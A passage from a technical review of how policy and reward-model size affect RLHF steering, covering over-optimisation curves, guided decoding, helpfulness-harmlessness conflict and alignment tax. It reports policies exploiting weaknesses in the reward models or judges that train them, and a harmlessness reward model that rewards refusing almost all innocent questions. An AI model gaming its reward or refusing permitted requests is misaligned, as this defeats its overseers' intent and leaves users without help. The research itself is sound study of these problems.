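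Asking for a second attribute usually weakened control of the first, and larger models weren't reliably less affected. When the prompt also specified a level of persuasiveness, the average humour score fell by 0.34 for Gemma 4B but by only 0.09 for Gemma 12B. In the Llama family, it fell by 0.21 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one. The larger Llama still scored higher (0.39 against 0.20), but its score was about half what it had been when humour was the only request.

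## What happens when the policy grows and the reward model does not?

With a fixed reward model, a larger policy usually ends up writing better text than a smaller one, but it may improve less during steering. This matters to developers who move to a larger policy but keep their reward model. Experiments on this question mostly measure overall quality or reasoning. A few cover helpfulness and harmlessness together, but they don't report how much each gained from a larger policy.

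### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far they could optimise a policy against an imperfect reward model before the policy's true quality fell. Asking people to rate replies throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They steered policies with the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

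One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters picked the reply it scored highest from increasingly large sets of samples. From 10 samples it picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 it picked a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a gold reward of −0.34. The reward model had scored the tornado at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23. From 30,000 samples it picked a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold reward than the sponge.

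Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts rises and then falls smoothly. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. A higher α raises the gain at any given distance, while a higher β makes it fade sooner as the policy moves away from its start. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and equals β times d there.

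If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 with a gain of 1.36. The gain falls back to zero at a KL divergence of about 55. The formula can't describe very light steering because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it probably fails near that point.

### Two policies, one reward model

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size by using the same 12-million-parameter reward model to steer policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also almost the same. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

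They had expected a larger policy to over-optimise sooner. On the fitted curve, two policies that peak at the same distance must have the same ratio of α to β, so a smaller gain means both are smaller. In the invented example, a larger policy with an α of 0.7 and a β of 0.35 would still peak at a KL divergence of 7.4, but its gain would be 0.95 instead of 1.36.

Gao and colleagues point out that two policy sizes can't establish a trend. They also report in a footnote that the larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps. Comparing the two policies after equal training could therefore make the larger one look more resistant to over-optimisation simply because it had moved less from its starting point.

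Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem. Its KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, depends only on the number of samples, so choosing from 16 replies gives about 1.8 for a policy of any size. The larger policy's smaller gain was most visible with best-of-n sampling, so unequal KL divergence can't fully explain it.

Both policies were GPT-3 models, which are small and old by current standards. Gao and colleagues warn that their policies couldn't actively manipulate the reward model, and that the pattern may not hold for policies that can.

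### A high starting point or a weak reward model?

A larger policy could gain less because its replies are already good, or because the reward model can't tell its good replies from its very good ones. A simplified version of best-of-n sampling separates these explanations. If the gold rewards and the reward model's scores for a policy's replies follow a joint normal distribution, then

expected gain = ρ × σ × m

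Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and m is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 replies, m is about 1.77.

| Invented policy | σ | ρ | Gain from best of 16 | Gain with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| Large, with more uniform replies | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.24 |
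| Large, with replies that are harder to judge | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1.77 |

The two large policies gain the same amount, but a better reward model would help more if the replies are hard to judge. Gao and colleagues don't report σ and ρ for their two policies, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. They suggest that a larger policy may be better at imitating the human demonstrations used before steering. That would give it a higher starting point without making it better at learning from the reward model.

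*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger policies, with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, reinforcement learning raised average scores on mathematics, programming and science tests by 4.4 percentage points for the smallest policy and 1.9 for the largest. These tests have correct answers, so the reward model's biases couldn't affect the marking, but the results may not carry over to attributes such as humour.

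A higher starting score probably doesn't explain the whole decline in gains. The smallest policy averaged 32.3% on the three tests before training, so its 4.4-point gain removed about 6.5% of its errors. The largest policy gained 1.9 points, which would have removed the same share of its errors only if it had started at about 71%. The two gains would be equal in log-odds only if it had started at about 88%. Either score would have been very high for a model of that period.

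Hou and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward model may explain why larger policies gain less. However, larger policies still gained less with a bigger reward model of 200 billion parameters.

The training method may also have limited results. In tests with multiple samples per prompt, using the reward model to choose among finished answers improved results considerably more than training on its scores did. The reward model could therefore be used to identify better answers that the policy did not reliably produce after training. Hou and colleagues also ran most of their experiments on the smallest policy and kept the training strategy fixed across sizes, so the strategy may have suited that policy best.

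With a fixed reward model, a larger policy may still gain more than a smaller one on some attributes. As the odds calculation for rare jokes showed, a policy that starts out joking slightly more often can gain much more from steering. A larger policy could therefore gain more on humour but less on harmlessness, provided that the reward model recognises the extra jokes.

### Larger storytellers with the same small judge

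*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies creative writing, which is closer to humour than mathematics is. Its reward models, or judges, are language models that read two stories and choose the better one. An answer-only judge gives its choice immediately, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge chooses between them, and training makes the chosen story more likely.

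The gold evaluator is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counts as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs kept out of training. Raychev and colleagues used it to rate policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with 4-billion-parameter judges. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The table gives the highest rating for three of the four policy sizes.

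| Policy | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1,013 | 1,048 |
| 4B | 1,488 | about 1,353 |
| 8B | 1,736 | about 1,434 |

These ratings imply that the gold evaluator would choose the 8B policy's story over the 4B policy's about 81% of the time with the answer-only judge and about 61% of the time with the reasoning judge. A judge half the size of the policy was therefore still useful, but the benefit of the larger policy depended heavily on the type of judge.

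This is consistent with the smaller gains that Gao et al. and Hou et al. found, because the Elo ratings measure how good the stories were after training, not how much training improved them. A larger policy could start far ahead, gain less and still finish with a higher rating.

Larger policies also peaked earlier with the reasoning judge. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of roughly 460 training steps, the 4B policy around step 320, and the 8B policy around step 130. A 320-step run that suited the 4B policy would therefore have trained the 8B policy well past its peak.

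In a separate comparison using a 4B policy and a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by the judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two scales aren't comparable, but a falling gold rating alongside a rising training rating is the pattern that over-optimisation produces. The 8B policy may have exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues say their results don't establish this.

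Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly changed the KL divergence at the peak. The early peak could be consistent with that finding if the 8B policy moved further with each training step, although their own larger policy moved less per step. Raychev and colleagues' surviving KL records are too smoothed and incomplete to show whether the 8B policy did so. Each curve also comes from a single training run, and another run might have peaked at a different step.

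A high gold rating doesn't guarantee that people would enjoy the stories. When the 4B policy trained with a 4B answer-only judge reached its highest rating, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. The gold evaluator compares two stories at a time, so it could easily miss repetition that would be obvious to anyone reading many of them.

The gold evaluator is also an answer-only model from the same family as the judges, so it may favour policies trained with answer-only judges. A different language model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training and chose those from policies trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm an advantage. This check covered only 4B policies, so the evidence on policy size still depends on the gold evaluator.

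### Guiding a large policy one token at a time

A developer who can't afford to train a large policy can use guided decoding to steer it with a small reward model. An ordinary reward model is poorly suited to this because it is trained to score finished replies, while a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some methods score unfinished replies, but those scores can be inaccurate. Others finish a reply for every candidate token before scoring it, which is slow.

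Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use a reward model that is itself a language model. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its score for a whole reply is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. It learns from comparisons between replies, as ordinary reward models do. With one reward model for each attribute, the guided probability of the next token is

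p(token) ∝ p₀(token) × p₁(token)^(w₁/β) × … × pₙ(token)^(wₙ/β)

Here p₀ is the frozen policy's probability, the other probabilities come from the reward models, and each w is a preference weight. The products are rescaled so that the token probabilities sum to one. A smaller β gives the reward models more influence.

Suppose the reply to the tax question starts with "You should", and the next word can only be "hide" (your income), "claim" (your deductions) or "marry" (an accountant). The table uses invented probabilities and a β of 1, and puts all the weight on one attribute at a time.

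| Next word | Policy alone | Harmlessness model | Humour model | Guided towards harmlessness | Guided towards humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hide | 60% | 10% | 15% | 16% | 77% |
| claim | 39% | 80% | 5% | 84% | 17% |
| marry | 1% | 10% | 80% | 0.3% | 7% |

Guidance towards harmlessness works well because the policy already gives "claim" a high probability. Guidance towards humour makes "marry" about seven times as likely, but it also makes the policy more likely to suggest tax evasion, since the humour model gives "hide" a higher probability than "claim". If a larger policy gave "marry" a 5% chance and "hide" 56%, the same humour model would raise "marry" to 28%. A small reward model can therefore produce a bigger gain in a larger policy if that policy is more likely to start a joke.

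Xu and colleagues tested how well a fixed 7B reward model guides frozen Tulu 2 policies with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, measuring only overall quality. They compared the guided policies with versions that Tulu 2's developers had trained directly on human-style preference data. The guided policy beat the trained one at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, guidance achieved a little over 70% of the improvement that direct training did. That share fell to 50 to 60% when the evaluation compared replies with GPT-4's instead of the unguided 7B policy's.

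The 7B reward model still improved the 70B policy considerably, but it captured less of the available improvement than it had at smaller policy sizes. One possible reason is that direct training can use everything the larger policy has learned to interpret the preference data, while the reward model is trained on the same kind of data without that knowledge.

### Does a small reward model impose a ceiling?

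Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, argue that there is a limit to how well this kind of guidance can work, because the large policy ends up imitating the small reward model. Under the combination rule, this would happen when β is small. If β fell from 1 to 0.1 in the tax example, each humour probability would be raised to the tenth power, and "marry" would become almost certain whatever probabilities the policy assigned. With β at 1, the policy's probabilities still strongly affect the result.

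Shen and colleagues try to avoid the ceiling with LLMdoctor, which gets its training signal from the large policy. They prompt the policy to behave helpfully and then unhelpfully, and compare the probabilities it gives to each token in existing replies. Tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two prompts get the largest rewards, positive in replies that people preferred and negative in those they rejected. A small model learns from these token rewards and then guides the large policy. If a larger policy distinguishes helpful from unhelpful behaviour more clearly, the small model would get better training data without growing.

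Shen and colleagues report that LLMdoctor outperforms earlier guidance methods and even direct training. This supports their method as a whole but doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding a ceiling.

Results from policies with 7 and 65 billion parameters suggest that the ceiling isn't absolute. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) guided both policies with 7B reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. PARM replaces GenARM's separate reward models with a single one. A small set of added parameters changes with the preference weights, so the model can learn how to trade one attribute against the other.

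Lin and colleagues asked the policy for help committing insurance fraud without getting caught. When guided entirely towards helpfulness, it listed several methods. When guided entirely towards harmlessness, it refused and suggested legal ways to save money on insurance. With equal weights on the two, it said that a good way to avoid getting caught was to make sure all claims were accurate and properly documented.

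The table compares the two methods at both policy sizes. The mean inner product is the sum of the attribute scores, each multiplied by its preference weight, averaged over all the requested weightings.

| Method | Hypervolume, 7B policy | Hypervolume, 65B policy | Mean inner product, 7B policy | Mean inner product, 65B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 99.34 | 114.76 | 0.80 | 1.81 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 121.73 | 2.59 | 3.46 |

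Assuming the same reference point at both sizes, making the policy nine times larger increased hypervolume by 15.4 for GenARM and 8.4 for PARM. These gains suggest that the policies did more than imitate their reward models. Replacing GenARM with PARM on the 7B policy increased hypervolume by 14.0, almost as much as GenARM gained from the larger policy. For a developer who already has a 7B policy, redesigning the reward model would be far cheaper than running a 65B policy.

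Lin and colleagues use the mean inner product to measure how well replies match the requested preferences, but it also rises when replies improve in general. PARM's mean inner product rose by 0.87 when the policy grew from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Because the preference weights sum to one, adding 0.87 to every helpfulness and harmlessness score would produce the same increase. The 65B policy could therefore have written better replies without following the weights any more closely.

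### Which attribute gained more at 65 billion parameters?

These experiments don't show whether helpfulness or harmlessness gained more from the larger policy. Lin and colleagues report numbers only for the two attributes combined. They plot the separate scores as Pareto fronts, which they use to compare methods, not policy sizes.

Xu and colleagues also plotted fronts for GenARM on 7B and 65B policies. GPT-4 compared each guided policy's replies with those of the unguided policy of the same size, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A 60% win rate at 65B is therefore against a stronger opponent than a 60% win rate at 7B. Exact numbers from the plots would let us compare how much guidance helped at each size, but not how good the two guided policies were on a common scale.

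They also weighted the attributes differently. As the coefficient for helpfulness fell from 1 to 0, the coefficient for harmlessness rose from 0 to 5. Equal coefficients could produce a different balance between the two attributes, even with the same policies and reward models.

Lin and colleagues included humour in another experiment, where reward models with 1.1 billion parameters guided Llama 2 7B Chat. PARM's hypervolume for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour was 82.12, compared with 44.38 for GenARM. This shows that a much smaller reward model can guide a policy on three attributes at once, and that the reward model's design matters a great deal. But they tested only one policy size and again reported the attributes together. Llama 2 Chat also comes in 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. Guiding those with the same reward model and reporting separate scores would show how humour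 and harmlessness compare as the policy grows.

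## What does a larger reward model improve?

A larger reward model is usually more accurate at picking the better of two replies, and a policy can train against it for longer before true quality falls. The evidence for both improvements is good for overall quality and reasoning but weaker for attributes that depend on taste. In one experiment, training with the smaller of two reward models produced the better general assistant.

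### Better ranking and more room to optimise

In the earlier formula for best-of-n sampling, the expected gain is proportional to ρ, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the gold rewards. The same assumption of normal distributions links ρ to ranking accuracy, the share of random pairs in which the reward model prefers the truly better reply:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

If a larger reward model raises ρ from 0.6 to 0.8, its accuracy rises from about 70% to about 80%, and the improvement grows by a third.

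Gao and colleagues prove that extra optimisation never does harm when a reward model's score equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, each extra point of score brings half a point of gold reward on average, however high the score goes.

In those experiments, though, gold reward eventually fell, so some of the errors must differ from ordinary noise. For example, a small reward model scored the riddle answer about a tornado above the sponge answer. Replies like that are too rare to affect accuracy on ordinary pairs, but heavy optimisation makes them common. Two reward models could therefore rank ordinary replies equally well and still differ in how far a policy can safely be optimised against them.

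Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same comparisons. They left out two smaller reward models that did little better than guessing. Larger reward models led to higher gold rewards, and the coefficients of the fitted curves changed smoothly enough to predict the peak gold reward from the reward model's size.

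For reinforcement learning, the curve d(α − β log d) fit the results with the same α at every reward model size. Only β changed, and it must fall as reward models grow, because larger ones gave better results. The table illustrates this effect with α set to 1 and three invented values of β.

| β | Gain at a KL divergence of 1 | Gain at a KL divergence of 7.4 | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak |
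|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (smallest reward model) | 1.00 | 1.36 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 (largest reward model) | 1.00 | 1.90 | 106 | 3.09 |

All three reward models improve a lightly steered policy by about the same amount, although the curve is less reliable in that range. When the policy is heavily steered, the largest reward model improves it far more than the other two do. Best-of-n follows a different curve, d(α − βd), and both α and β change with the reward model's size.

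This is one reason rare attributes might benefit more from a larger reward model. In the earlier worked example, the same bonus raised funny replies from 5% to 51% and harmless ones from 80% to 98.8%. The first change requires a KL divergence of about 0.87 and the second only 0.17, so humour uses about five times as much of the divergence a policy can accumulate before its quality falls. Both divergences are small, however, so the difference would matter mainly when training continues towards rarer or better jokes.

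Gao and colleagues may overstate the benefit of size, because their gold model came from the same GPT-3 family as the reward models. The largest reward model, half the gold model's size, may have matched its judgments partly because the two models were similar. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with human comparisons, which avoid that problem. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. In one run the two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores.

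The paper concludes that larger reward models are more robust. But both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so the test can't detect a bias that both reward models learned. If the crowdworkers tended to prefer long replies, for instance, the second reward model would give high scores to a policy that had merely become long-winded.

### Better at reasoning, worse at general preference

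Hou and colleagues trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters in nearly the same way and used each to steer the same 9-billion-parameter policy. They tested each with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and a variant called GRPO, and with 4 or 16 sampled replies per prompt. The table shows how many points the policy gained when the larger reward model replaced the smaller one.

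| Test | PPO, 4 replies | PPO, 16 replies | GRPO, 4 replies | GRPO, 16 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +2.1 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +2.5 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +0.3 | +0.7 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +1.5 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.6 | −1.7 | +1.7 | −0.8 |

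All 16 reasoning results favour the larger reward model, by 1.4 points on average. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, but it is harder to explain by chance why all 16 favour the same model. However, the results are not independent. They all come from one pair of reward models, so a lucky training run for the larger one would have improved all 16.

The larger reward model led to lower MMLU scores in three of the four comparisons. With PPO and 16 replies, the policy scored 69.4, two points below its score before reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues note that MMLU depends heavily on what the policy learned in pretraining, which a better reward model can't add to.

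When Hou and colleagues removed the reasoning questions from AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well replies suit human preferences, the smaller reward model had a clear advantage on the rest. This is the most important result for attributes such as humour. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted the noise in the human comparisons, learning accidental or mistaken choices as if they were real preferences.

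This is plausible because the same reward models learned reasoning from labels that marked answers as correct or incorrect, and those labels contain fewer mistakes than people's choices between two conversational replies. Gao and colleagues could not have seen the problem in their main experiments because their gold model always marked the reply it scored higher as the better one.

Still, Hou and colleagues did not test the explanation. Bai and colleagues' results count against a general version of it, because their reward models also learned from human preferences and became more accurate roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. The 32-billion-parameter model may instead have learned something about preferences in its training data that didn't apply to AlignBench, or its policy may have over-optimised the reward. A direct test would compare each reward model's accuracy on its training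 pairs and on new pairs from the same people. If the larger model did better on the training pairs but worse on the new ones, it would be overfitting.

If noise is the cause, humour should suffer more than most attributes, because people often disagree about what is funny. Noise in the test labels also makes improvements in a humour scorer look smaller than they are. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, a scorer that is right on 80% of pairs will agree with 62% of the labels, and one that is right on 90% will agree with 66%, so a ten-point improvement shows up as four points. Having several readers label each joke would reduce this problem and help to show whether a larger scorer had really stopped improving.

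Some of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste rather than noise. If half the readers love puns and half hate them, a larger reward model may learn more precisely that puns are average, which helps neither group. Enlarging the common joke classifier also wouldn't teach it which jokes are good. The Reddit joke scorers described earlier did about equally well at different sizes.

### Learning two attributes that conflict

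Size may help most when a single reward model has to cover several attributes, as it often does. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which then counted as the worse one in training.

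Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison scored much worse than chance on the other. To do that, a model must have learned a rule that favors the wrong answer in the other kind. For example, preferring the fuller answer works for a question about tax deductions but fails for one about robbing a bank.

Larger reward models did better on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons at once, and the proportions of the two in the training data affected them much less. Bai and colleagues report this without testing a cause, but one may be that larger models are better at telling the two kinds of comparison apart. For example, if the fuller answer were correct in 75% of helpfulness pairs and 25% of harmlessness pairs, a model that always preferred it would get only 25% of the harmlessness pairs right. A model that could tell the two kinds apart could choose the less full answer in harmlessness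 pairs and get 75% of both right.

| Share of harmlessness pairs in training | Accuracy with one rule | Accuracy with a rule for each situation | Benefit of learning the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 10% | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| 5% | 72.5% | 75% | 2.5 points |

When the mixture is uneven, learning the distinction improves training accuracy only slightly. A small model may use its limited capacity to learn something that improves accuracy more, while a large one can learn both. By the same reasoning, a larger reward model might be better at learning when a joke is welcome, since most prompts in an ordinary dataset don't call for one.

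Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the conflict in much smaller models, three from the SmolLM2 family with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and three from the GPT-2 family with about 124, 355 and 774 million. At each size, they trained separate reward models on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons, and both together, with three random seeds for each.

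The study's main conclusion is that mixed models don't consistently match single-attribute models. But in the SmolLM2 family, the gap in accuracy shrank as the models got larger. On comparisons kept out of training, the mixed model was about 6 points less accurate than the average of the two single-attribute models at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend, with gaps of about 5, 3.5 and 6 points from smallest to largest model.

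XSTest contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful, so it shows what the SmolLM2 models learned. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy on prompts that should be refused, and the second is accuracy on prompts that should be answered. Guessing would score 50 on both.

| Training data | 135M | 360M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 13 / 87 | 10 / 91 | 13 / 96 |
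| Harmlessness only | 97 / 8 | 98 / 6 | 100 / 4 |
| Both | 70 / 66 | 90 / 67 | 98 / 68 |

Neither specialist reward model improved at the other's task as its size increased. The harmlessness model scored refusals higher on almost all prompts, so its largest version was wrong on 96% of innocent questions. Increasing the mixed model's size raised its accuracy by 28 points on prompts that should be refused but by only 2 points on innocent questions, which is well within the margin of error for 250 prompts.

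The order was different among the specialists, each tested on its own kind of comparison. From the smallest SmolLM2 model to the largest, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 74.5% for helpfulness and from 70.6% to 73.8% for harmlessness. Helpfulness gained one point more, but three seeds per model are too few to be confident in a difference that small. Which attribute benefits more from a larger reward model may therefore depend on whether one model is trained on both.

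The helpful specialists also show why accuracy on ordinary pairs isn't enough. Tanwar and Atanasova tested them on LLMBar pairs in which the worse reply looks helpful but doesn't do what the user asked. The largest SmolLM2 specialist chose the better reply in 32% to 41% of these pairs, depending on the subset, and the smallest in 16% to 34%. Size helped, but even a model that ranked three-quarters of ordinary pairs correctly usually preferred the worse reply here. A policy trained with that reward model would often be rewarded for replies that only look helpful.

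### What the two attributes share inside the model

To find the source of the conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova examined neurons, the individual values that a layer computes from the text. They set to zero the 10% of neurons most active on each kind of data. Without its harmlessness neurons, the harmless specialist lost 12 points on harmlessness tasks. Without its helpfulness neurons, the helpful specialist lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks but gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks, as if those neurons had been interfering with harmlessness.

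Neurons shared by the two sets made up about 50% of all the neurons in either set, compared with 30% for sets picked at random from the same layers. Tanwar and Atanasova then set groups of neurons to zero in the mixed model.

| Neurons set to zero in the mixed model | Change on harmlessness tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both attributes | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
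| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

With that much overlap, the shared group must be about twice as large as either of the others. The size difference probably can't explain why removing it did at least five times as much damage.

To test whether shared neurons simply carry information that both attributes need, Tanwar and Atanasova copied these neurons' values from each specialist into the mixed model and recorded whether the two sets of values moved its accuracy in the same direction. Scores range from −1 (always opposite directions) to 1 (always the same direction). On harmlessness tasks the score was −0.50, compared with 0.38 for random neurons, which is good evidence of conflict. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, which is little evidence either way.

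The published results for shared neurons are averages over the six models, so they can't show whether larger reward models keep the attributes further apart or just have enough other neurons to compensate for the conflict. The largest model was about a thirtieth of the size of Bai and colleagues' largest, which had 52 billion parameters. The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest, if combining the attributes is difficult for small reward models but mostly possible for large ones.

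### More comparisons or a larger model?

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on a larger reward model or on more comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that neither could fully substitute for the other. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold reward, while four times as much new data helped substantially.

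They warn that the threshold may be specific to their setup, because it contradicts some of their other internal findings. If it holds elsewhere, someone with 1,000 comparisons between jokes should collect more before paying for a larger model.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a law for how far comparisons can take a policy:

gain ≲ σ √( 2 × min( K, log(pM) ) )

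M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit.

The first part holds because a policy that is initially independent of the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K) by moving a divergence of K. The second part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and, the theory assumes, give no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those replies that suit the prompt, and the highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

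Returns from data diminish quickly under this law. If we ignore p, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 40%, and doubling the data after that adds less than 3%. The law also implies that developers should let a policy move further as they collect more comparisons, with K growing in line with log M. They can't use it to calculate the right value of K, because p is a theoretical quantity that is hard to measure for a real dataset.

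Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n with up to 8,192 replies. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward at every size. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the square-root form. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels, but they tried this only with the two smaller reward models, so the test doesn't show whether noise harms larger ones more.

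The size of the reward model doesn't appear in the law, but it can still matter. A real reward model learns a lot about language before it sees any comparisons, and it uses this knowledge to score replies unlike those in its training data. The theory rules out this ability, which may be stronger in larger models. In the experiments, each size had its own fitted line, and the lines could have the same shape even when one was well above another.

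Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest version covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the amount of data. Hou and colleagues separated the two effects by training reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. Among datasets of the same total size, those with more questions and fewer solutions per question worked better. If humour is similar, a reward model would learn more from 10,000 jokes if they covered 1,000 subjects rather than ten.

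### A better design at the same size

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, improved a reward model by giving it two kinds of lesson. It has one output for overall preference, which learns from pairs of replies, and another that predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

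total error = error in predicting which reply people chose + squared error in predicting the ratings

Both outputs use the same internal representation of the text, so what the model learns for one is available to the other. The ratings help it learn to detect differences in quality that a single choice doesn't capture. The pairs are easier to collect in large numbers, which makes up for the shortage of ratings.

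Zhang and colleagues compared this design with several others, using the same two-billion-parameter base model for each and a seven-billion-parameter gold model. The steering prompts came from a different source than the reward models' training data, which makes over-optimisation more likely. One earlier method, which scores length separately from quality, raised gold reward slightly with best-of-n but lowered it with reinforcement learning. Another did the reverse. The joint model beat all the other methods in both settings.

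Training the two outputs as separate models and combining their scores was less successful. With best-of-n, the combination did worse than an ordinary preference model because the model that predicted ratings was weak. After joint training, the preference output worked about as well alone as with the ratings added.

Zhang and colleagues also report that a jointly trained 7-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline that used the same attribute ratings. However, joint training also uses preference pairs, so some of the advantage may come from this extra data rather than from the design.

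This is compatible with the trouble Tanwar and Atanasova's small models had learning two things at once, because their mixed models had to express two conflicting attributes in a single score. Zhang and colleagues instead use separate outputs and assume that people tend to prefer replies with higher ratings. Under that assumption, they prove that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute rating.

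Humour may not fit this assumption, since a joke can make a reply both funnier and less helpful. Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average, so a correct and coherent but dull reply would satisfy it. Anyone adding humour to the ratings would need to check its accuracy separately and include enough prompts where people wanted a joke.

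## Do larger models pay a smaller alignment tax?

In the best-known experiments, larger models had a smaller alignment tax. An alignment tax is the general capability a model loses when developers align or steer it, such as the two points that Hou and colleagues' policy lost on MMLU. A gain is called an alignment bonus. In two papers, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported taxes in small models and bonuses in models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Both papers measured how capability changed when a model was made a better assistant in general, so they don't show whether steering humour or any other single attribute reduces capability less in a larger model.

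### Where the claim comes from

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues used seven models with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They pretrained all seven on 400 billion tokens of the same mixture of text, so differences in pretraining data can't explain differences between sizes.

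Askell and colleagues aligned their models mainly with a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They tested each model with and without the prompt. For the programming tests, they first trained the models further on Python code. One of these tests, HumanEval, gives a model the name and description of a function and checks whether the code it writes works. With the prompt, small models did significantly worse on HumanEval, while the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better. The pattern was the same on a second programming test, QuixBugs. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused the smaller models.

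On Lambada, however, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that didn't clearly depend on model size. Training the models to behave as if they had read the prompt also caused a small loss. But changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did. In these tests, adding the prompt also meant presenting each question as a message from a human to an assistant, so part of any tax or bonus could come from the new format.

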